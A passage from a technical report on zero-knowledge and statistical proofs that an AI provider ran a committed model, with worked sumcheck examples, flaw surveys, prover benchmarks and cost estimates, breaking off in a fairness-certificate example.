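The other common method uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The provider takes a fixed public list of points, multiplies each by the corresponding number in its data, and adds the results to get a single point, which is the commitment. The commitment is binding as long as nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the multiplier that turns one point into another.

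*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), a study of the resources that proofs use, compared the two methods on one block of a language model. With hashes, the proof was about seven times larger, but the prover took a third less time and the verifier about 60% less. The two versions also used different fields, which may explain part of the difference.

Opening a commitment reveals something about the data, so making a proof zero-knowledge takes extra work. *Sable* omits zero knowledge because it is meant for models whose weights are public. If a provider used it for a secret model, a client who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct every weight. FlashProve, the Anthropic-led prototype, hides the weights, but each of its commitments covers a limited number of requests, roughly 16 million according to Help Net Security.

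### Sumcheck

Many of the claims to be proved have the form "this long list of terms adds up to this total". The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier test such a claim without adding up the terms. Take the polynomial

> *g*(*a*, *b*) = 3*a* + 2*ab* + *b*, modulo 97.

The prover claims that its values add up to 10 when *a* and *b* each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. With four terms anyone could just add them up, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion. The protocol runs as follows:

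1. The prover leaves *a* open, adds over *b*, and sends the resulting polynomial, *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 8*X* + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 9 = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes 8 × 5 + 1 = 41. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 41.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*) = 15 + 11*Y*. The verifier again adds the values at 0 and 1: 15 + 26 = 41.
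4. The verifier picks another challenge, say 7, and computes 15 + 11 × 7 = 92. She then works out *g*(5, 7) for herself. It is 15 + 70 + 7 = 92, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 11. If it sends the true polynomial 8*X* + 1, the verifier catches it in step 1, because 1 + 9 isn't 11. The prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 9*X* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. But this line meets the true one only at *X* = 0. At the challenge 5 it gives 46 instead of 41, so the prover now has to defend another false claim, that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 46. It can send 15 + 16*Y*, which passes the check in step 3 because 15 + 31 = 46. At the challenge 7 this gives 127, which is 30 modulo 97. The verifier computes *g*(5, 7) = 92 and rejects the claim.

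A cheating prover goes undetected only if a random challenge is a point where a false polynomial and the true one have the same value. The chance is at most 1 in 97 in each round, so at most 2 in 97 overall. In general, with *n* variables, degree at most *d* in each, and a field of size |*F*|, the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most *nd*/|*F*|. *Sable* draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. For 30 variables and degree 3, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

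### From sumcheck to a whole model

The polynomial *g* also encodes the list 0, 1, 3, 6. It is the only polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that takes these values at the four combinations of 0 and 1. Every list or matrix whose dimensions are powers of two has a polynomial like this, called its multilinear extension, and others can be padded with zeros to fit. Where no variable is 0 or 1, the extension's value is a weighted sum of all the entries, so checking one random point tests all of them.

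Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's work. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the verifier picks 2 as the random row position and 3 as the random column position:

- At row position 2, the extension of *A* mixes its rows with weights −1 and 2, which gives (5, 6).
- At column position 3, the extension of *B* mixes its columns with weights −2 and 3, which gives (8, 10).
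- The extension of *C*, mixed in both ways, gives 100, which is 3 modulo 97.

If *C* is correct, its value must equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100, and it does. This one sum replaces a separate check of each entry. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the extension of *C* would have given 106, which is 9 modulo 97, and the two sides would not have matched.

Since 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is a sum, the prover can run sumcheck on it. That leaves one claim about the extension of *A* and one about the extension of *B*. If *B* holds a layer's weights, the provider settles the claim about *B* by opening the commitment. If *A* holds the previous layer's outputs, the prover must prove the claim about *A* next. The proof therefore works backwards through the model from its final output to its input, both of which the verifier knows. Cryptographers call this kind of chain a GKR protocol, after its inventors,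 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in the usual way takes about *n*³ multiplications, but once the provider has the product, proving it correct with sumcheck adds work that grows only with *n*².

### Table lookups

Exponentials and activation functions take many additions and multiplications to express, so the provider and verifier agree in advance on a table of every valid input-output pair. The provider then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

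One widely used method, LogUp, does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the computation looked up 4, 9 and 4 again. Then, for every *Z* at which the fractions make sense,

> 1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) + 1/(*Z* − 4) = 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the computation used that entry (zero for the entry 1). If the computation had used a 5, the left side would include 1/(*Z* − 5), and no counts on the right could match it. The provider commits to its lookups and counts, and then the verifier picks a random *Z*. A series of sumchecks confirms that the two sides are equal. When the lookups are pairs, the protocol first combines each pair into a single number using random weights.

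The same method works for the rounding example, where the remainder had to be between 0 and 7, because those eight numbers can also be listed in a table. *Sable* counts about 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the verifier has sent a fresh challenge after each message. A refused applicant would have to keep her phone connected to the bank for the whole exchange, and nobody else could check the result later. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for this exchange by having the bank compute each challenge itself, as a hash of the statement and all the messages up to that point. In the sumcheck example, the bank would hash the claimed total 10 and the message 8*X* + 1, among other things, and use the result as the challenge in place of 5. The phone recomputes the hashes when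 it checks the file. The bank can't simply choose a convenient challenge, because any change to a message changes the challenge unpredictably.

However, the provider can try false messages in private until one produces a challenge that lets it pass. In the toy example, where a false sum survives up to 2 times in 97, around fifty attempts would be enough. Real systems therefore need a far smaller error. *Sable* gives its error as 2⁻¹⁰³. A provider that computed the hash 2⁶⁰ times, about a billion billion, would have at most about one chance in nine trillion of forging a proof.

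### Why proving is expensive and checking is cheap

Xia and colleagues timed six proof programs and compared some of them with ordinary runs of the same computation. Proving one layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model took 249 to 341 times as long as computing it. They give four reasons why proving takes so much longer.

- Arithmetic. AI chips are built for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Field elements have between 31 and about 256 bits, and the chips' specialised matrix units went unused in proofs until very recently.
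- The size of the witness. A server that runs a model can discard most intermediate results as it goes, but a prover has to account for every one of them. Proving a single step of fine-tuning (a light form of retraining) on a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on one card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.
- Commitments. The prover has to encode and hash all of the data it commits to, or combine it with points on a curve. Committing to one polynomial with 268 million coefficients, and proving the result, took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.
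- Memory. The witness often doesn't fit on one chip, so the prover has to move data back and forth. A fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model needed more than a 40-gigabyte card could hold but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

The slowest stage varies with the prover and the length of the prompt. In zkLLM, a prover for language models, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (36%) for prompts of 1,024 tokens, but recomputing the witness took 44% for prompts of 2,048. In another prover, sumcheck took 80% or more of the time for a single block. Speeding up one stage therefore speeds up the whole proof by less. One design that made sumcheck eight times faster made the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and when Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM, the total time stayed at 29 seconds.

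Some of the work doesn't grow with the size of the request. The provider can commit to a model's weights once and reuse the commitment for later requests. In the fine-tuning tests on the seven-billion-parameter model, opening the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while opening the intermediate values took about 6 seconds for the shorter input and 55 for the longer one.

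The verifier avoids nearly all of this work. She checks a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds, each with a few additions and multiplications. She tests a matrix product at one random point, and checks the weights through a small number of openings, without holding the weights. In most published systems that prove a model's answers, checking takes between milliseconds and a few seconds, but in the fine-tuning prover it took 14% to 31% as long as proving.

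### What the guarantee rests on

The sumcheck bound *nd*/|*F*| holds however much computing power the prover has, but the other parts of a proof need assumptions. Depending on the scheme, the commitment is binding only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or only if nobody can solve discrete logarithms on the chosen curve. The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

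Nobody has proved that any real function meets these conditions. Most practical cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that mathematicians don't know for certain that such functions exist. Cryptographers trust the ones in use because they have survived many attempts to break them.

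Some proof systems also require a setup before use, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Chaliasos and colleagues note that anyone who keeps the numbers can forge proofs. A bank that ran the setup alone could therefore give its customers proofs of false claims that would pass verification. Systems that need no such secret, including those built on hashes, are called transparent.

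The applicant's phone also needs the right description of the computation. Lookup tables and rounding constants affect every answer, so the weights alone don't fully define a model. *Sable* requires the client to get a short digest of these tables and constants from an independent registry, along with the commitment to the weights, because a provider that supplied the digest could choose the tables.

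### Flaws in deployed proof systems

People have to turn this design into software. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 security flaws in proof systems, reported between 2018 and 2024. They drew on 107 audit reports, 16 separate disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects.

| Where the flaw was | Flaws | A false statement could pass | A true statement could fail | Secret data could leak |
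|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations describing the computation | 99 | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Software implementing the proof system | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Application using the proofs | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Compiler producing the equations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 124 | 14 | 3 |

Nearly nine in ten of the flaws broke soundness, meaning a bank could use one to make the applicant's phone accept a false claim about its model. The most common flaw was a set of equations too weak to rule out every wrong answer, which accounted for 95 of the 99 flaws in the equations.

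The survey covers publicly reported flaws, so it can't show how common flaws are or how many remain hidden. Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack that had exploited such a flaw, and many of the reports didn't demonstrate that an attack would work. The systems surveyed were mostly blockchains and related financial software, not systems for proving claims about AI models. But a third of the flaws in the equations came from mistranslating ordinary program logic, and the survey's examples of logic that is hard to translate include fixed-point arithmetic, which integer versions of models use heavily.

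Research code for language models can have the same weakness. Xia and colleagues found that the version of zkLLM they tested didn't tie the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone altered the weights. They describe this as a limitation of the code. A bank using that version couldn't prove that it had used the committed model.

A flaw can also lie in the theory. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that a standard GKR-type proof system can fail after the Fiat–Shamir transform is applied. Whatever hash function the designers choose, there is some computation for which a dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted. Cryptographers already knew of such failures, but only in protocols designed to fail. The result doesn't contradict the security proofs in the random oracle model, because those proofs assume a random function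 and a real hash function isn't one.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the paper exciting as theory but didn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the circumstances it needs are still highly contrived. The protocol is a standard one, but the computation has to be unusual. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that two programs that always give the same answers can differ in whether their proofs are safe. Any guarantee therefore depends on how the program is written, which is another reason for the applicant's phone to take the program from a public source that experts have examined, and not from the bank.

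### Machine-checked protocols and verifiers

One response to these flaws is to have a computer check the security argument itself. Lean now has a library for this, *ArkLib*, which describes security proofs for such protocols as long, probabilistic and intricate, and warns that a single soundness bug can be catastrophic. Song's *FlashProve-Next*, like FlashProve, uses Lean for both its soundness proof and its verifiers, in 28 modules with no unproved steps.

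Other projects deal with the equations, where most of the surveyed flaws were. The security company Zellic exported the equations for part of an existing proof system, Plonky2, into Lean. Its staff wrote a readable definition of what that part should compute and proved that the equations match it.

The program that people run is harder to verify, because programmers usually write it in a different language from the proof. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated production cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and used AI systems to find proofs that it was correct. The work was part of an Ethereum Foundation project to verify proof systems for its blockchain.

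The prover's software gets less attention. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified, and people have to audit it by hand. This doesn't threaten the applicant, who relies only on the verifier. But Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, lists zero knowledge as a property of the prover, so an error there could expose the bank's weights.

Computer-checked proofs also depend on assumptions they don't prove. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Anthropic's model to formalise the main theorems behind thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. This gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from the stated assumptions, but it couldn't show that those assumptions, such as the strength of a hash function, are true.

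### The discoveries of 2026

AI systems overturned or weakened several beliefs about hard problems in 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the algorithm still doesn't run in polynomial time, and that P versus NP remains open.

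Proofs of model computations depend on the strength of particular hash functions and elliptic curves, not on this hypothesis, and one-way functions may exist even though the hypothesis is false. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption. The result would affect these proofs if someone used the new algorithm to attack a real hash function faster than known methods can.

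Attacks on specific cryptographic schemes are a more direct concern. In a joint statement in early December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the schemes. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to a timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

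Several provers for language models, including zkLLM and DeepProve, also use elliptic curves, though not that one. Like them, *NanoZK* (2026) depends on discrete logarithms, which a large quantum computer could compute. It is unclear from the joint statement whether the new weaknesses extend to the curves in these systems. *Sable* and FlashProve build their commitments from hashes instead, and Xia and colleagues describe hash-based systems as "plausibly post-quantum".

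AI attacks may eventually give researchers more reason to trust the cryptographic assumptions that withstand them. In July, Anthropic's model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that none of these provers uses. Willison (2026) afterward quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hoped that in the best case researchers would gain real confidence in the hard problems they have identified.

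If someone broke one of the curves, a bank that could use the attack could prove that a different set of weights matched its old commitment. The bank would have to publish a new commitment built from hashes, and customers' phones would have to reject proofs against the old one. Proofs that customers had checked before anyone could carry out the attack would still be good evidence.

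## Measured costs of proofs for language models

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens. By November 2026, the fastest provers needed roughly a fiftieth of that time per parameter and token, and one of them worked on a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. The new systems also differ in how much of an answer they prove.

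### Published benchmarks

Most of these systems run on graphics processors (GPUs), which also run the models. Xia and colleagues compiled the figures below for DeepProve, for the company Attestable's prover and for most of the zkLLM row. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security and from a comparison in *Sable*. The last row describes a statistical check that requires less computation, which Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues proposed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

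The rows are not directly comparable because the hardware, security levels, number formats and input lengths all differ. Xia and colleagues give this warning about the figures they compiled, and it applies equally to the other rows.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU | 803 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7B model) | Yes |
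| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Server processor | 174 tokens a minute | Not listed | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
| *NanoZK* | One small transformer block | Server processor | 94 s | About 6 kB | 1.7 s (attention part) | Yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Not listed | Unconfirmed |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per window | 17 to 21 s | Yes |
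| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, one reply | One RTX 6000D GPU | 450 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s | By design |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 64 tokens | One RTX 3090 GPU | 5.8 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | No |

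(A MiB is about 5% larger than an MB.)

The proofs also differ in how much they cover. A FlashProve proof covers one token of a reply by default, a *Sable* proof covers every token, and FlashProve-Next proves only a sample of the computation. The row for *NanoZK* covers one block of a small network because the test machine ran out of memory on anything much larger. *NanoZK* projects about 14 minutes of proving and 83 kB of proofs for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 such blocks.

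The proving times exclude work that the provider does once per model. Committing to the model's weights took another 986 seconds with zkLLM and 39 minutes with FlashProve.

*Sable* gives a rough scale for comparing systems, the proving time divided by both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. FlashProve took 0.56, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token, and *Sable* took between 0.48 and 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model. Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since *Sable*'s GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. The scale also favours systems tested on short inputs, because part of the proving work grows with the square of the input length.

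Attestable's numbers are the hardest to assess. The company claims a speed of 53 to 77 tokens a second, but Infobae reports that Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The team tested it on a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve works only with models of this type. According to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's report, an earlier prover, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

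FlashProve's headline speed is about 110 tokens a second on one H100. This counts every token the model processes, including the user's question, so it isn't the speed of proving new text. It also depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes 223 seconds. That is about nine seconds of GPU time per request, but each user waits nearly four minutes for a proof. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name, reports that FlashProve needs 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt when it handles one request alone.

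If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, nine seconds costs a little under one cent. The 39 minutes of preparation add almost nothing to the cost of each request, because they cover about 16 million requests.

Help Net Security reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing across the test runs, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was the time vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took to read a prompt with the same model on eight H100s. At a ratio of 72, proving one request in a hundred would add 72% to the GPU time a provider spends reading prompts. The ratio would be lower for a whole request with a long reply, because writing a reply takes longer per token than reading a prompt.

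The default setting proves little about a reply. The prover takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens (very roughly 750 English words) and proves that the committed model ranks one particular token as the most likely to come next. It treats everything else in the window as input. A provider could therefore generate the first 199 tokens of a 200-token reply with a cheaper model and only the last with the advertised model, and a default proof of the last token would still be valid.

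An optional FlashProve setting checks every token of a stored reply in a single proof. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed. But the setting accepts some tokens that weren't the model's top choice, which gives a dishonest provider more room to alter the reply. FlashProve also doesn't check where a reply should end. If the model wrote "You can claim a refund if you apply by Friday", the provider could cut the sentence off after "refund" and the shorter reply would still pass.

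Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype and doesn't maintain the code. Ticong notes that the company hasn't announced any plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

### *Sable*

The proof in *Sable* covers every generated token, the rule for picking tokens at random, and the rule for stopping, so a provider can't cut a reply short. Checking the random picks added 0.08 MiB to the proof and had no measurable effect on proving time.

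A proof for a 4,096-token request takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which costs 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. Running the same request through *Sable*'s own serving software takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents. Proving is about 50 times as expensive as answering, or about 90 times if the provider would otherwise have used a faster 8-bit version of the model.

These ratios come from requests with very long prompts and replies of only 16 tokens. Proving time depends on the combined length of the prompt and reply, and hardly at all on how that length is split between them, but the model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. The ratio would therefore be smaller for a single user who asks for a long reply.

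A lender that used a language model in its loan decisions could easily afford 6.4 cents per applicant for a proof. A chatbot company that handled ten million requests of this size a day would pay $640,000 a day to have a proof for each one.

Longer conversations cost more to prove. A proof for 16,384 tokens takes over six and a half minutes and costs 28 cents. A 32,768-token sequence doesn't fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory. Proving four 4,096-token sequences together lowers the price to 4.4 cents each, but anyone who checks the combined proof needs to see all four prompts and replies. A provider therefore can't combine the requests of different users without showing them one another's conversations.

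The proof is inconveniently large. *Sable*'s developer plans to shrink it with recursion, in which the provider makes a second, much smaller proof that the first one passes the check. He estimates that the first stage of recursion would add about 10% to the proving work. So far he has built only the part that handles hashing.

### FlashProve-Next

In Song's FlashProve-Next, the provider keeps its ordinary floating-point software and adds a program that records intermediate results. After the reply, a background prover commits to the record and proves that a random sample of it followed the declared rounding rules.

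The guarantee depends on two thresholds, both 0.5 by default. One is the share of the computation that may be wrong, and the other is the share of the reply's tokens that may break the rule for choosing them. Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass.

In the version that uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, a dishonest provider can retry in private until the samples miss the bad pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the work is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance of succeeding within 2⁶⁴ attempts is below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the thresholds for bad work from 0.5 to 0.1 would take 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times the proving work.

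Song defends the default by arguing that providers who cheat to save money usually change a large part of the computation. Sending a request to a smaller model makes every piece of it wrong. In one test, compressing the numbers in all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the pieces wrong, or 100% under the rule that FlashProve-Next uses to attribute errors to earlier steps.

This argument is weaker for long inputs. A language model's attention step compares each token with every earlier token, and most of those comparisons barely affect the result. A provider could skip many of them and stay within the permitted rounding error. In tests on a four-billion-parameter model with inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the maximum possible saving was between 34% and 55% of the computation. It fell to between 19% and 37% if the server also recorded one extra number for each attention result.

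The only full-size proofs of complete replies so far are for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 600 million parameters. Proving one reply took 450 seconds of GPU time and about 570 seconds overall, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. That test used 153 samples and an externally supplied random seed, with a target error of about one in a million. A test on a four-billion-parameter model used only six samples. Song proved one component of a 30-billion-parameter model in 1.5 seconds, but that proof didn't connect the component to the reply the user received.

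Recording the intermediate results also reduces the service's throughput. On the four-billion-parameter model, the loss ranged from 1% for a single short request to 13% for eight simultaneous long requests.

At these costs, a provider can't afford to prove every reply. Song proposes that the provider commit to all its replies but prove only a random sample of at most 1%, to keep the cost of proving below the cost of serving. Most users would get no proof of their own answer and would have to rely on the risk of an audit to deter cheating.

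### A cheaper statistical check

Anchuri and colleagues save even more work by checking a single path through the network. The server runs the model as usual and commits to every intermediate value. The client then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one number at random in the model's final output.
2. The server reveals that number, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the committed weights that connect them.
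3. The client recomputes the number and compares.
4. It picks one of the revealed values at random and repeats the process, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

If the server ran a substantially different model, its intermediate values won't fit the committed weights, and the client will probably find a mismatch on the path.

With Llama 2 7B, the server needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its values and the client needed 12 milliseconds to check a path. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The revealed values total about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for a zkLLM proof.

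The method gains speed by weakening soundness. The security argument covers a server that runs a different model and honestly reports the values it computes. It relies on an observed statistical difference between models, which nobody has proved must exist. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge intermediate values that would lead to a chosen wrong output. They checked about 3.5 million paths through forged computations of the Llama model, and in every case the forged values were far from the real ones. The test inputs were only ten tokens long.

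A provider trying to avoid detection might change only a few neurons. Checking a single path could then detect the changes as rarely as one time in *N*, where *N* is the number of neurons in the widest layer. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the chance is about 0.02%. The method is therefore a poor fit for a person who wants to check one important answer, but it suits a service that many people check repeatedly and whose provider would be penalized if anyone caught it.

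The client and server must also exchange messages. Removing this exchange with the Fiat–Shamir transform is an open problem, partly because a single check misses cheating too often.

### The integer version and the usual model

FlashProve and *Sable* both prove that an output came from an integer version of a model, which doesn't always produce the same words as the usual version.

In tests on two sets of text, FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit model disagreed about the most likely next token at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Real disagreements aren't independent, but the measured result was similar. Ticong reports that when the FlashProve team compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point runs with the integer model's top choices, none matched at every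 token.

Under the default rule, an honest provider that served the ordinary model would therefore fail many checks. Users couldn't tell these failures from ones caused by a provider swapping in a cheaper model. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the integer version, so users need to know whether it is as good as the ordinary model.

*Sable*'s developer compared three models with their *Sable* integer versions and with versions in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that providers already use to save money. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

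| Model | Version | Same next token as the original | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | Integer | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | Integer | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
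| | Integer | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer versions choose a different next token about three times as often as FP8 does, but they lose less than two percentage points on either test. Many of the changed tokens evidently don't affect whether an answer is right, but they can change how the model writes. Under the test conditions, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original.

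FlashProve's developers ran no tests of this kind, so there is no comparable evidence about how well its integer version performs tasks.

More precise arithmetic would reduce the loss in prediction quality but increase proving time. *Sable* stores the numbers that attention compares in 8 bits. Using 12 bits removed 37% of the loss on Qwen2.5-32B. Its developer estimates that proving this version would take 30% longer for a 4,096-token request and 68% longer for a 16,384-token one. *NanoZK* reports no measurable loss of prediction quality from its 16-bit lookup tables, but its developer has produced full proofs only for small blocks.

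On one GPU, *Sable*'s software generated 27.5 tokens a second for a single user with the integer version, compared with 25.3 for an FP8 version. With 32 users at once, the integer version was about a fifth slower than the FP8 version.

Companies that test a model before approving it should test the integer version if the provider's proofs will cover that version. It picks a different next token from the original at one position in seven, so good results for the original are only indirect evidence about it.

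### What a user's device would have to do

Neither FlashProve nor *Sable* needs a GPU to check a proof. With FlashProve, the device checking the proof downloads a 6.5 MB commitment for the model, and then 18.8 MB for each proof. Checking takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, and using 24 threads saves only four seconds.

A *Sable* proof for a 4,096-token request is about 141 MB and takes 18.8 seconds to check on one core of a server processor. Most of that time is overhead from the programming language, and the developer expects a fully compiled checker to take only a few seconds. Checking would probably be slower on a phone than on the processors tested.

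For someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and checks every answer, the burden would be roughly as follows:

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Download per day | 376 MB | 2.8 GB |
| Download per month | 11 GB | 85 GB |
| Computing time per day | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |

A laptop on home broadband could handle either. On a phone, the *Sable* downloads would use up many mobile data plans within days. Checking only important answers is much easier, and someone refused a loan would need to check just one.

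After receiving an answer, a user would also wait between one and four minutes for a FlashProve proof, or at least a minute and a half for one from *Sable*, before downloading and checking it. This delay is tolerable for a letter refusing a loan, but not for a live conversation in which the user acts on each reply immediately.

*Sable*'s client must also convert the text into tokens itself, because the proof is about tokens. It needs the complete input, so a company that adds secret instructions to its users' questions couldn't use *Sable* as it stands. Song's design commits to such instructions along with the weights.

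In *Maverick*, the server runs the model without making a proof, and the user's computer checks the large multiplications as the results come in. This removes the long wait for a proof, but the client program used up to 6.5 GB of memory with Qwen3-32B and 7 GB with Llama 4. Many laptops have that much to spare, but few phones do. The user also has no proof file to show to a court or regulator.

### Keeping the weights secret

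Companies that sell access to their best models generally keep the weights secret. This rules out *Sable* in its present form, since anyone who collected enough proofs could reconstruct the model. It also rules out the path check by Anchuri and colleagues, in which the server reveals some of the weights each time. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take much less work than proving the whole computation, but they haven't built this.

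FlashProve hides the weights and leaves the architecture public. However, Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address. According to Song, the computer-checked privacy theorem covers requests proved one at a time, while the published speed comes from batches of 24.

FlashProve-Next is intended to hide more, including the number of layers and whether the model is a mixture of experts. The current version still reveals the rough dimensions of some models, and Song has not finished the privacy proof for the faster prover that produced the 450-second result.

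Hidden weights also make it harder for users to know what model they are getting. Song describes the *Hollow-LLM Attack*, in which a provider commits to a nominally enormous model but fills much of it with zeros or other trivial weights. The provider can then run it cheaply and still issue valid proofs for its answers. Anyone can recompute the commitment from an open model's published weights to confirm that it belongs to the real model, but users of a closed model need someone they trust to have examined the committed weights.

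## Prototypes that prove a constraint to the person judged

A model that scores loan applications can be far smaller than a language model, which makes it practical for a bank to prove more than which model it used. Researchers have built prototypes that prove something about how the model treats people, and most of them concern fairness. The value of these proofs depends largely on choices made outside the cryptography, such as which people count as similar and whose data the bank uses.

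### A radius of equal treatment

FairProof gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness for her own case. Yadav and colleagues start from the following definition. Let *x*₀ be the applicant's details, *f* the bank's model, and *d* a measure of how different two applications are. The model is *ε*-individually fair at *x*₀ if

> *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀) for every application *x* with *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *ε*.

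The largest such *ε* is a radius around the applicant within which everyone gets the same decision. For *d*, Yadav and colleagues use straight-line distance but give sensitive attributes such as sex or race a weight of zero. Two people who differ only in sex are therefore at distance zero, and the model must give them the same decision.

Suppose a bank computes

> score = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × savings

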